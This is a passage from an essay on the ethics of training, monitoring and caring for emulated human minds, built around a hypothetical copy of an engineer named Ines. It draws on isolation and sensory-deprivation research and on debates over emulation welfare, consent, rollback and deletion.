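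Ordinary training also changes what people want, without being brainwashing. A copy who has spent two years repairing valves may come to love the silence underwater or take pride in a difficult weld. She can explain what she likes about the work, compare it with other things she has enjoyed, and get bored with it later. If the company instead gave her a burst of artificial pleasure after every weld, she might want to weld just as much, but she would feel the pleasure whether or not the work deserved it. The company should tell her about any such reward beforehand and let her switch it off.

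Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing an AI to have particular motives is not generally wrong, although some ways of doing it may be. The method matters more for an emulation of an existing person, because the person has motives before the designers begin.

### Emma and the ten wrongs

Bradley and Saad imagine a company, OpenMind, that uses nearly all of these methods on an emulation named Emma to make her both useful and safe. It watches her thoughts, stages situations to see how she behaves, and alters her mind or erases her memory when it dislikes the result. It also makes her averse to reflecting on her own values. Emma lives through about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years before OpenMind gives customers limited access to her. During that limited access, copies of her go through another ten billion subjective years of testing. Bradley and Saad count ten ways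 in which OpenMind wrongs her. Each wrong could easily occur, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all of this.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma | Whether a company might do it to Ines's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for use, foreseeing the harm | Yes, if it cares only about the repairs |
| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her | Yes, if it keeps only the best copy |
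| Suffering | Uses pain, stress and fear to shape her | Yes, if it trains her harshly |
| Deception | Misleads her about where she is | Avoidable, if it tells her when she is in a simulator |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs and goals that it dislikes | Yes, if it edits what she wants |
| Surveillance | Watches her thoughts without her knowledge | Avoidable, if it asks her first and sets limits |
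| Exploitation | Sells her labour without paying her | Avoidable, with fair pay and a real way out |
| Confinement | Stops her from leaving its systems | Avoidable, if she can move to other hardware |
| Stunting | Holds back some of her abilities | Yes, if it allows her to learn only the job |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or contracts | Depends partly on the law |

OpenMind does much of this because it fears what Emma might do. She begins with no settled character and no past, so her makers have to give her values before they can trust her. Ines's copy begins as a sane adult who has spent years working safely with other people, so the company has far less need to reshape her. It can avoid most of the ten wrongs by treating her as it would a human employee, though it may have to give up some profit.

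Bradley and Saad think that, besides avoiding the ten wrongs, one must show that there are no other serious wrongs that nobody has thought of. A mind unlike a human one might suffer in ways that people can't imagine. This seems far-fetched for a copy in a virtual office but less so for a copy with many arms and senses that no human has had. If she says that something about the machine is unbearable but can't explain what, the company should believe her and stop.

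OpenMind might try to justify its methods by getting Emma to agree to them. Bradley and Saad reply that her consent would come too late, because OpenMind needs it before the process begins and she will give it only after the process has shaped her. She also couldn't give informed consent while OpenMind was deceiving her. Her mind changes so much that agreeing at one stage would not show that she agreed at the next. They also think that consent to something harmful that benefits others needs stronger evidence than usual, just as doctors check consent more carefully before removing someone's kidney to give to a stranger than before a routine operation that helps the patient.

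Ines's copy can avoid the start-up problem in a way that Emma can't, because she first wakes with values that the company hasn't yet changed. If engineers explain a proposed change to her then, she can answer before the training has influenced her. The company should therefore ask about any change to her wishes at the beginning, not after a year of training has made her keen to please. If she refuses, it shouldn't ask a more heavily trained version of her and prefer that answer. If she agrees, her consent doesn't extend to later changes.

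The copy's early agreement is weakest when the change would remove her ability to regret it. A person can reasonably accept a drug that might make her drowsy, because she'll notice the drowsiness and can stop taking it. But a copy changed to approve of everything the company does would also approve of the change, so she wouldn't see it as a problem to correct. Even well-informed consent from the unaltered copy shouldn't be enough for such a change.

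### Whether owners would copy only the docile

Perhaps no company would bother to change what a copy wants, because it could copy somebody obedient instead. Hanson often reasons that emulations will behave as people usually do, but he also says that only a small, hand-picked group will be copied many times. In a 2016 review of Hanson's book for Econlib, Caplan asked why owners wouldn't pick the most robot-like people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", in which case most emulations would be nothing like most people.

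Caplan later argued that most humans wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would at first control whom they copied and what life the copies woke up to, and with nothing to stop them they would act in their own interest. Owners normally struggle to find out what a worker can really do, but they could find out by experimenting on copies, then use threats to make them do it. As the economy of emulations grew, treating them well would cost more and more, while the emulations would be docile and unlikely to rebel. He concluded that a large majority would in effect be slaves "with little human personality". This doesn't trouble him, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

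In a reply quoted in a follow-up at Econlib (2016), Hanson said he saw little reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, though he had never claimed that none would be. He argued that most people in history haven't been slaves, even where competition was fierce, and that slaves in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany weren't known for high productivity. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that docility isn't especially productive today either. Hanson also pointed out that scanning would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as emulations or die against their will.

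Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in Hanson's summary of the history of slavery were wrong and that others were open to dispute. Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, also raised a practical difficulty with Caplan's claim about close control. An owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four of their years at a time. Threats work badly on workers whom nobody is watching, unless the owner has other emulations to trust as overseers.

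One half of Caplan's prediction could also be right and the other wrong. Owners might find cruelty unprofitable and still choose to copy people who never complain. Hanson's evidence about slave labour counts against the cruelty but has much less bearing on whom owners would copy. It is also unclear whether very docile people would be best at every job. A seabed operator has to report her own mistakes and refuse to start a repair that she thinks will fail, and someone who always does as she is told may do neither. This argument is weaker for simple, repetitive tasks, for which a company could well prefer obedient people.

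Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* offers a definition of slavery that helps to judge Ines's case. Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and calls someone a slave when another person holds all three. A company that owns a copy's hardware holds all three in practice unless something prevents it. It can make her feel pain, choose what her body does and keep what she earns, however cheerful she is about it. Choosing an easygoing engineer to copy would only make the copy less likely to object, and the company would still have the same control over her.

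## Checking whether the copy is still sane and content

A company that controls a copy's surroundings, her body and the software running her mind also controls most of what outsiders can learn about her. Six months into training, she may tell every visitor that she is fine. Before relying on her answer, visitors need to know what could have gone wrong, what the signs would be, and whether she would notice it herself.

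### How a copy could come to harm

Some technical faults would look like illness or injury. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives two examples. Software that traces neurons through a scan can miss connections, and because connections probably store memories, the emulated person could wake with some of her memories missing. The computer also has to simulate the brain in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire in sync when they shouldn't. Halving the length of the steps typically doubles the computing, so operators have a financial reason to keep them long.

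Forking adds no scanning errors, because it only copies data. Ines's copies would have the same gaps in memory as Ines. But if the company ran them on cheaper hardware, with longer time steps or less precise numbers, they could develop faults that she doesn't have.

The other dangers come from the life the copy leads. Where human evidence exists, it mostly comes from people who went through something milder or shorter than she would.

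| Possible cause | How it might show | What the worry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the scan or model | Missing memories; neurons firing in step | Computer models of neurons, no human cases |
| A body that doesn't fit the mind | Sickness, clumsiness, terror when the machine is damaged | Short human experiments; conjecture for years of use |
| Too little sensation | Restlessness, a poor sense of time, seeing things that aren't there | Human experiments lasting minutes to days |
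| Isolation | Low mood, hostility, bad sleep, self-harm | Studies of prisoners and isolated crews |
| Long subjective age | Fixed habits, boredom, confused memories | Conjecture beyond a human lifespan |
| Running at another speed than her friends | Loneliness, losing interest in their lives | Conjecture |
| Knowing that she is the copy | Resentment, or a feeling that her life belongs to someone else | Conjecture |

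Two years of training would not make Ines's copy unusually old, but a company that kept copying its best worker from her latest checkpoint could end up with someone who remembered three hundred years. Nobody has observed a human mind that old. The difference in speed between Ines's copy and ordinary humans would affect her much sooner. If she ran at a thousand times human speed and a friend slept for eight hours before answering her message, she would wait about eleven months for the reply.

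### Days in the dark

The seabed machine might have cameras, sonar and pressure sensors but no sense of taste, smell or warmth, and in muddy water the copy might see very little. The closest human evidence comes from experiments on sensory deprivation.

The largest sensory deprivation experiments took place at a US Army post in California between 1959 and 1961. According to *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966), 401 of 551 soldiers volunteered after doctors had screened them for physical and psychiatric problems. The researchers randomly chose 176 of the volunteers to spend four days alone in dark, almost soundproof rooms. Each man had a bed, food and a toilet, and could leave whenever he asked. Sixty-five (37%) left early, mostly complaining of boredom and restlessness. Some of the isolated men believed that somebody was hiding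 in the room or had flashed pictures on the walls.

After four hours, the men who would later leave early overestimated how long they had been inside by an average of 3.7 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for those who stayed. The men who left early were also more restless on the second day. An assessor could watch a copy for the same warning signs. Isolation also made some of the men easier to influence with propaganda, so the company shouldn't ask a copy to agree to anything while she is alone in the dark.

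It is hard to know how much of this distress came from the darkness and how much from expecting to be distressed. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put 20 male students, one at a time, in an ordinary lit room for four hours. Ten of them first met an experimenter in a white coat, saw a tray of emergency drugs, signed a legal release and learned how to use a panic button. The other ten were told they were only there for comparison. The first group reported or showed significantly more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation, such as wavering walls and trouble concentrating, though neither group had been deprived of much sensation. Orne and Scheibe thought the discomfort was real and that the warnings had helped cause it.

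Expectation doesn't fully explain the effects of sensory deprivation. In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (2014), Daniel, Lovatt and Mason had 36 people sit for 25 minutes in a dark, silent chamber with no panic button, and for the same time in an empty office. Half were prone to hallucinations and half were not. On a questionnaire about psychosis-like experiences, the prone group's average score rose from 37 in ordinary life to 49 in the chamber, and the other group's rose from 14 to 27. Both groups scored lower in the office than in the chamber, and nobody asked to stop. In a later experiment with 46 people, described in *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (2015), Daniel and Mason found that anxiety at the time and proneness to hallucinations predicted the increase, but suggestibility did not.

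Brief sensory deprivation can even be pleasant. Garland, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, offered 75 anxious and depressed people six sessions of floating in a dark, quiet pool or lying in a reclining chair. No serious harm occurred, and participants reported more good experiences than bad ones. Those who could choose how long to float stayed for an average of 75 minutes, compared with 53 minutes for those who had one-hour sessions.

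This suggests giving the copy short shifts on the seabed that she can end herself, and a rich virtual world to return to. The company still has to tell her about the risk of a breakdown, but it can do so calmly, and a weekly check-up needn't look like preparation for an emergency.

### Months with few other people

The evidence on longer isolation comes mainly from prisons, where solitary confinement usually means 22 or more hours a day alone in a cell. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies covering 382,440 prisoners, but could combine symptom scores from only five, with 4,517 prisoners. Those who had been in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations worse than other prisoners. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner from solitary had worse symptoms than about 67% of the others. In one large study, people who had spent time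 in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as other former prisoners to die by suicide within a year of release.

These comparisons can't fully separate the effects of isolation from the reasons guards isolate someone. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025), a review of solitary confinement as a punishment, describes a study of 134,188 people in New York jails. In that study, the odds of self-harm were about ten times as high among those who had received this punishment. But the reviewers also found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of receiving it, so some of those who harmed themselves may have been unwell before they were isolated.

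Volunteers on long simulated space missions are closer to the copy's position, because they agree to go and have work to do. The Mars-500 project shut six healthy men in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, and Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, tested them every week. One man reported usually slight symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Another slept worse and worse and made most of the crew's errors on a test of alertness. Two more gradually stopped keeping the same sleeping hours as the others, and the remaining two showed no problems. The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as with one another, which suggests that a copy's relations with the company could matter as much as her relations with other copies.

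More than half of the variation in the men's answers came from stable differences between them, and most problems appeared early and lasted. For Ines, this means that watching the first copy closely for a few months might reveal a weakness well before it became serious, but the other three copies would probably have the same weakness. A short trial could also miss slow harm. Isolation had little effect on stress or sleep in the 105-day pilot study for Mars-500, while in the full mission the men's blood sugar began to rise only around the end of the first year (*Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*).

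All of these people differed from the copy in ways that matter. They kept their human bodies, lived at the same speed as their families and knew that their old lives were waiting for them. The soldiers had nothing to do, whereas the copy would have a demanding job. Most of the prisoners had not chosen isolation, and many had been ill or violent beforehand. The copy would have some advantages, since the company could give her companionship, sunlight and a good meal in software at almost no cost. The human studies show which problems to look for, but they can't be used to estimate how often copies would break down.

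### Testing the copy against Ines

The simplest check is to have a computer compare the copy's data with the checkpoint before she wakes, to confirm that nothing changed in copying. This would catch a damaged file, but not an error that Ines also has or a fault in the hardware that will run the copy.

Once she is running, assessors can test how she thinks and behaves. Linssen and Koene propose many tests for comparing an emulation with the living person it came from, and most would also work for comparing a copy with Ines. The lowest-level tests measure how often neurons fire and whether too many fire together. In others, the person has to remember letters from a few steps back in a sequence, or sort cards while the rules change without warning. Assessors can also ask about private memories and set problems from the person's own profession. The emulation should match the person rather than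 get the highest score, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

Ines has to take these tests before the fork. Otherwise, the company could get her earlier answers only by running the checkpoint again, which would create another person just to take the tests. If the original runs at the same speed as the copy, assessors can later compare the two to see how much Ines would have changed without the training. If the copy runs much faster during training, the original will hardly have changed, so assessors should compare the copy mainly with her own earlier results.

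A large set of tests will also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags a healthy person 5% of the time, the chance that a healthy copy fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One bad result should therefore lead to a second test, not a diagnosis. Passing every test doesn't prove that the copy is healthy either. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

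Shulman suggests that operators could also observe an emulation's software directly. They could see whether she was asleep or her neurons were firing in step. Reading her thoughts would be much harder because, as Linssen and Koene point out, nobody can yet generally work out what recorded nerve signals mean.

The assessors shouldn't work for the company. Shulman warns that competition could push operators to adopt changes that make emulations more productive, even if those changes also raise the risk of insanity. A company under that pressure would be a poor judge of its own results. The assessors also shouldn't all be copies of Ines. Another Ines would quickly notice an out-of-character joke or turn of phrase, but she might share the copy's blind spots.

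### What the copy can tell us about herself

Asking the copy how she feels is still essential, because no outside test can replace her account of what it is like to live in the machine. Sandberg told Live Science that philosophers might begin to learn something about whether software can suffer once they could ask a human emulation whether she felt conscious and was in pain. But the copy's answer can be wrong even if she is honest and no engineer has altered her mind.

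The soldiers in the dark rooms lost track of time. They said their eating and sleeping no longer followed any pattern, but switches on their beds, refrigerators and toilets recorded a clear daily rhythm throughout.

People also hide their troubles. Before the Mars-500 mission, the crew answered a questionnaire that measures how far someone tries to make a good impression. The man who later reported depression scored 25 out of 100, and the other five scored between 56 and 81. Basner and colleagues say that others in the crew may have had such feelings without admitting them. A copy who wants to keep her job, or fears that the company will delete her if she complains, has a much stronger reason to hide her troubles.

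Direct alteration creates a worse problem, because it can change the part of the mind that does the reporting. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) retells a thought experiment by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a surgeon replaces a patient's brain with software one thin layer at a time. After each layer, the patient confirms that she feels no change. Her answer is reassuring only if she could still notice a change and say so. Some people with brain damage sincerely insist that a paralysed arm is working normally, so a person can lose an ability without knowing it.

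Editing a copy to be cheerful can make her reports about her own welfare useless as evidence. Suppose that 5% of copies are seriously unwell, and that 95% of healthy copies but only 30% of unwell ones say they are fine. If a copy says she is fine, the chance that she is unwell falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.30 ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.95), or about 1.6%. If engineers have edited the copies to be cheerful, so that 95% of the unwell ones also say they are fine, the chance stays at 5%.

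A complaint from such a copy would still be strong evidence, because she made it despite the editing, but assessors could infer little from her silence. Sandberg suggests in Gizmodo that an emulation might have a life not worth experiencing or be unable to express its wishes. After any change to a copy's mood or motives, assessors should therefore rely more on what the engineers did not change, such as her sleep, her attention and how she treats her friends.

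### Illness and honest change

The tests can show that the copy is no longer like Ines, but not that the copy is ill, because two years in a new body should change anyone. Linssen and Koene expect even the move from a living brain to software to change a person's needs, goals and personality, and they recommend testing an emulation immediately after it starts, before those changes affect the comparison. A low match with Ines on the first morning suggests a fault, but the same result in month 20 may only show that the copy has had a different life.

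A copy can also match the original closely and still be ill. If Ines was depressed when she agreed to the fork, a perfectly faithful copy would be depressed too.

Assessors should look instead at whether the copy can still run her own life. They should check whether she knows where she is and what she has done recently, and whether she can explain why she has changed her mind and change it again if she learns something new. They should also check whether she can sleep, concentrate and enjoy anything. Unusual habits alone don't show that she is insane. One member of the Mars-500 crew lived on a cycle of about 25 hours and was often asleep while the others worked, which was inconvenient but wasn't insanity.

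Suppose one copy says in month 15 that she hates the seabed, misses her old friends and wants to design boats. She gives her reasons clearly and sleeps well. She is sane but wants a different job. A second copy says she adores the work, but she has stopped sleeping and believes the pumps are sending her messages. The company may find her easier to employ, but she needs help.

The company would be tempted to confuse these cases, because treating the first copy's refusal as a symptom would give it an excuse to edit the refusal away. Assessors should never count disliking the job, or wanting to leave it, as evidence of illness. They should also record contentment separately from sanity, since a sane copy can be deeply unhappy.

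### What 59 healthy copies would show

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 5% of copies break down. It trains 59 copies, and none breaks down. If the true rate were 5% and the breakdowns were independent, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of copies that can support this claim. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

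| Copies trained without a breakdown | Breakdown rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Expected breakdowns if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% or more | 0.05 |
| 4 | 53% or more | 0.2 |
| 59 | 5% or more | 2.95 |
| 299 | 1% or more | 14.95 |

If the true rate is 5%, a trial of 59 has about a 95% chance of causing at least one permanent breakdown. The trial can reveal a dangerous rate only if someone breaks down, so making it more informative also makes it more likely to hurt someone.

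Each of the 59 copies is a person, so a trial that might be acceptable for testing pumps is not acceptable here. In Ines's case it would be absurd, because it would be expected to cause nearly three breakdowns just to find out whether a job expected to cause 0.2 was safe. The company would also have made 59 people to fill four posts, and would owe each of them a decent life afterwards.

Fifty-nine healthy copies might be weaker evidence than they seem. If Ines's copies would either all break down or all stay well, the first healthy copy shows that they stay well, and the other 58 add nothing. As evidence about other engineers, all 59 would count as a single case. A trial without breakdowns also shows only that the copies stay well for as long as the trial lasts. Of the 65 soldiers who left the dark rooms early, only 10 left on the first day, so a one-day experiment would have missed most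 of the departures.

If a company planning thousands of copies might still argue for a trial, it should at least train the trial copies one after another and stop at the first breakdown. If the true breakdown rate is 5%, it would start about 19 copies on average instead of 59, and at most one would break down. At a thousand times human speed, even the full series of 59 would take only about six weeks, so saving time is a weak reason to train them all at once.

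Assessors can learn more from each copy, and harm fewer, if they watch for early signs of trouble instead of waiting to count breakdowns. Stopping at those signs spoils the statistics, because nobody will know whether the copy would have recovered by herself, but that is a reasonable sacrifice when the subject is a person. The company's existing emulated engineers could also try the machine first, just as members of the research staff went into isolation before Myers and colleagues isolated any soldiers.

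### When to stop

Someone independent of the company should write the stopping rules before the first copy wakes, when nobody yet has two years of work to lose. For Ines's copies, reasonable rules would be:

1. The copy can stop the training at any time without giving a reason.
2. Training pauses if two weekly check-ups in a row show poor sleep, lapses of attention or a badly distorted sense of time.
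3. Self-harm, a wish to die or a lasting loss of contact with reality stops her training at once and pauses that of every other copy of Ines.
4. The company starts no further copy until the first has finished the two years and stayed well for some months afterwards.
5. After a permanent breakdown, the company starts no more copies unless the outside assessors have found the cause and agree that it can be removed.

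Only the outside assessors should be able to end a pause, and only if the copy wants to continue. A rollback must not erase earlier warnings from her record.

The first rule needs care in practice because many of the soldiers who asked to leave felt guilty, and quite a few tried to take back their request. When the copy asks to stop, the operator should therefore stop the training before discussing it, and she shouldn't lose pay or housing for asking. She can start again after a few days' rest if she wants to.

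Check-ups must be scheduled by the copy's subjective time. At a thousand times human speed, she lives through a week in about ten minutes, and her condition could worsen for most of a year while a human assessor was home for the night. The assessor could be another emulation running at her speed. Otherwise, the operator should pause the copy after each check-up until somebody has read the results. She wouldn't notice the pause, but she would miss that time with her friends outside.

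## Deciding what to do when a copy breaks down or is unhappy

Pausing a copy who is in trouble gives people outside the emulation time to think, but it doesn't help her recover. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. A copy who breaks down during two years of training has at least as strong a claim to care, since the company designed the training.

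In a paper quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg reasons that if nobody may take a biological human in some condition off life support, nobody may switch off an emulation in the same condition. He recognises that this could leave many emulated patients who need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asks when keepers should end the life of an emulation who has rights but whose life isn't worth experiencing, or who can't say what she wants, and whether they should store her indefinitely instead.

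Those questions are hardest when the copy can't answer them herself. An unhappy copy who is still sane can.

### When the copy can still decide

The copy who wants to leave the seabed in month 15 and design boats can still make her own decisions. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compares two explanations of why other people should respect a decision like hers. On the evidentiary view, people usually know their own interests best. On the integrity view, which he prefers, people shape their lives around their own character and convictions by making decisions. The integrity view better explains why adults may do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking.

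Both views support letting the copy decide. She is the best judge of what her machine does to her, because nobody else has spent fifteen months in it. It is also her life, so the choice is hers even if she would be richer and safer repairing pumps.

Her decision also overrides whatever she or Ines signed earlier. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later asks for one. When he is about to die, he begs for one. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him if he is sane at that moment, because he is still in charge of his life and has changed his mind.

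It is harder to say when a copy has lost the capacity to decide. Dworkin distinguishes the ability to make a particular decision from the general capacity to live by one's own values. A copy who can no longer understand her contract may still know whether she wants to live alone. He thinks a person has lost the general capacity when her choices keep contradicting one another or reflect no coherent character, and perhaps also when they break sharply with her earlier values. That last sign would be misleading in a retrained copy, whose values may have changed without any illness.

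A sane copy might also ask to die. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide. Such a right would be easy to abuse here, because the company would save money if she used it. Someone independent should hear the request and make sure that she has had real offers of treatment, different work and a long pause, since, unlike death, these can be reversed.

### What each remedy would do

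Some remedies help the copy who is in trouble, while others mainly replace her with somebody who isn't.

| Remedy | Effect on this copy | Effect only on a successor or the company | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New role or body | Removes the cause, if the job or the machine was the cause | None | Usually |
| Treatment | May relieve or cure her | Doctors may learn how to treat others | Usually |
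| Direct alteration | May repair a fault, or may only hide her distress | The company could copy the altered mind | Only if engineers keep the old settings |
| Rollback | Stops her; some views count this as a cure with amnesia | A healthier person starts from an earlier state | Only if the operator saves her latest state first |
| Pausing | Stops her suffering, along with everything else | Frees the hardware | Yes, while the record survives |
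| Slow retirement | Lets her live on at a low speed | Frees most of the hardware | Yes, but the calendar years she missed are gone |
| Deletion | Ends her suffering and her life | Frees the hardware and the storage | No |

A sensible first step is to give the copy a new job or body. This risks little, and if she recovers after moving into a virtual human body, the machine body was probably part of the problem. She may need to move gradually, because after two years with many arms, having only two could feel like an amputation.

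Treatment would include rest, company and someone to talk to at her own speed. If the emulation models brain chemistry, doctors could also give her simulated drugs, just as Sandberg proposes virtual painkillers for virtual mice. They should treat the patient they have, one drug at a time, rather than copy her ten times, try a different drug on each copy and keep the one who recovers. Copying her would turn one sick person into ten and might leave nine of them sick.

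Altering a copy directly is easiest to defend when engineers understand the fault. If her neurons began to fire in sync because the company ran her in time steps that were too long, engineers can repair the fault by shortening the steps. Deleting her despair is more dangerous, because it could leave the cause in place and remove the only sign of it. When a copy can't consent, engineers should try to restore her ability to decide, then stop and ask her about any further change.

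Pausing a copy costs little more than storage, and she feels nothing while paused. If she is in agony and nobody yet knows how to treat her, pausing may be the kindest choice. The danger is that nobody will restart her. She can't complain while paused, and the company saves money for as long as it waits, so a pause with no end date can become a deletion that nobody decided on. BioEdge asks whether emulations might have a right to run from time to time. At the least, every pause should have a review date and a named person outside the company who must carry out the review. The reviewer needn't wake her just to find out that she is still in pain, but should check whether doctors can now do more for her.

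### Living a year in a thousand

Slow retirement costs less per calendar year, but it also gives the copy less time to live in that year. According to Hanson, an emulation's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, probably down to at least a millionth of human speed. A retired copy run at a thousandth of human speed would therefore cost about a thousandth as much per calendar year as one run at human speed. She would experience only about 8.8 hours in that year, so a full year of retirement for her would take a thousand calendar years.

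Each year she experiences therefore costs about the same at either speed, unless hardware gets cheaper in the meantime. The company's yearly bill is smaller at the slower speed because she experiences less time per calendar year.

Running slowly also lowers her chance of surviving each year of her own life. Suppose there is a 1% chance each calendar year that a war, a bankruptcy or a new law shuts down her hardware for good. At human speed, she has a 99% chance of surviving the next year of her life. At a thousandth of that speed, her chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Hanson accepts that instability in the surrounding civilisation would limit a slow retiree's lifespan. He also thinks, as Reason reports, that the whole age of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time, and in two calendar years the retiree would live for about seventeen and a half hours.

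Running a copy slowly doesn't make her less miserable. At a thousandth of human speed, a panic attack that lasts twenty minutes for her would last two weeks for people outside, and a human who tried to comfort her would speak a thousand times too fast. Slow retirement is better suited to a copy who is well and has friends living at the same speed. Sandberg asks whether emulations have a right to live in real time, so that they can take part in the rest of society. A copy who retires because her training harmed her should at least be able to live at human speed, and should slow down only if she wants to. If she does, she should be able to speed up for visits.

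### Copies made to last an hour

Deletion is the only remedy that nobody can undo, yet Hanson expects it to be routine. He forecasts that most emulations will be temporary copies, which he calls *spurs*. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires when the work is done, often after a single subjective hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody learns from the work they do. Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death.

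Reason's review of his book quotes him as saying that deleting a copy a few hours old would usually be "a rather small loss", although erasing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great one. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will, argues that deleting a copy seems "at worst like property damage" as long as other copies exist, because someone can restore the deleted one from a backup. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports Hayworth's related view that identity consists mainly in memories, which could make deleting a branch permissible if the memories persist.

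These arguments depend on having a good backup, and the original Ines would be a poor one for a copy who had finished her training, because she remembers none of it. The comparison with property also ignores the copy's own wishes. Sandberg's account of death in Live Science allows for both points. He says death is bad partly because it may involve suffering, and always because it irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. An emulation who loses only the time since her last backup suffers what he calls a partial death, which doesn't seem as bad, though how partial it is depends on how much she loses.

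Hanson doesn't expect spurs, copies made for a single short task, to resist being ended afterward. Reason's reviewer doubts they would accept it, since each would be a fully aware person, but admits they would have little chance to resist because their makers would give them only enough computing time for the task. A spur who has no time to resist still hasn't consented, so her maker should ask her when the task is done whether she would rather retire, and let her if she would.

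That offer could become expensive. An emulation who made ten spurs a day and retired all of them at a thousandth of human speed would have 3,650 retirees after a year. Running them would cost as much as running 3.65 emulations at human speed, and that cost would grow by the same amount every year. An emulation who can't afford this should make fewer spurs.

Deletion might occasionally be for a copy's own good. Bradley and Saad think the best defence of destroying their fictional emulation, Emma, may be that her makers had harmed her so badly that living on would be worse. They point out that makers who used this defence couldn't deny having wronged her in other ways. Pausing her would relieve her suffering just as quickly, and she might later be cured. A copy might still have one good reason to prefer deletion, which is the risk of mind theft. Hanson expects most emulations to fear it, because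 a thief could torture or enslave the person whose record he stole. A copy who would rather have no record kept than run that risk should be able to say so while she is well.

### The collapse in month 24

Suppose the first of Ines's copies finishes her training and stays well, so the company starts the other three. In month 24, one of them breaks down and can't sleep or tell what is real. Her last healthy checkpoint is from month 18. The company wants to stop her and continue from that checkpoint, which it calls a cure with six months of amnesia.

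The description isn't absurd. A woman who hits her head may lose her memories of the previous six months, and nobody thinks she has died. The person who woke from the checkpoint would have most of the collapsed copy's psychology. If a copy keeps 97% of her direct psychological relations from one month to the next, as in the earlier illustration, she still has about 83% of them after six months. Her breakdown may have destroyed some of the rest.

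But the woman with the head injury recovers because her own brain heals, whereas rollback heals nothing in the copy who collapsed. If the operator loaded the month-18 checkpoint onto a second machine and left the first one running, there would be two women, and the healthy one's existence wouldn't help the sick one. Stopping the sick woman then wouldn't turn the healthy one into her. Stopping her before loading the checkpoint would change this only on a view like Nozick's, where a person's identity can depend on whether a rival copy is running.

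Rollback stops one branch and starts another from a point in their shared past. Philosophers can disagree about how bad that is for the branch that stops. If Parfit is right, it may be much less bad than an ordinary death. Losing ten minutes would matter very little on almost any view, so an operator could reasonably use rollback after a sudden hardware fault. But six months is long enough to make a close friend or decide to leave the job, and a successor who watched recordings of that time would be watching someone else live it. Since nobody knows which view is right, the company should treat a six-month rollback as ending one person's life and starting another's, unless the copy herself agreed to lose that much time.

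The successor has interests of her own. She wakes up at month 18 of the training, six months before the stage at which someone exactly like her broke down. If there is an even chance that a lasting weakness caused the collapse and would cause it again, her risk in resuming training is at least 50%, ten times the risk Ines accepted. The damage might also have begun before month 18, too slightly for the tests to detect. She would need to know all this before deciding whether to continue, and she should be as free to refuse as any other new copy.

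If the company goes ahead anyway, the operator should at least save the sick copy's state before loading the old one. She would then be paused instead of lost, and doctors might one day be able to treat her.

Bradley and Saad argue that backing Emma up at key moments might reduce the risk of wrongfully destroying her but increase wrongful creation. A backup can save a life only if someone runs it, and her makers might then be creating yet another person for their own purposes. Bradley and Saad also ask how often her makers should back her up, and how anyone could ensure that the makers wouldn't wrongfully destroy the backups in the end.

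Searching for a sound checkpoint could add to the number of copies. If the operator saved a checkpoint every five subjective minutes, there would be about 52,560 from the last six months. The quickest way to find the latest sound one is to test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, which takes up to 16 tests. But assessors would have to run each checkpoint they tested, so up to 16 more women might wake up in the middle of an examination, some of them already ill. The operator should instead rely on the results of the weekly check-ups, which required no extra copies because the copy took them as she lived through those months.

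Bradley and Saad's objection is much weaker against a backup that nobody starts. A stored record feels nothing, keeping it doesn't create anybody, and it may be a sick copy's only chance of recovery. The company can therefore keep a backup, provided it doesn't treat the record as a supply of replacement workers.

### Ines's directive and the copy's plea

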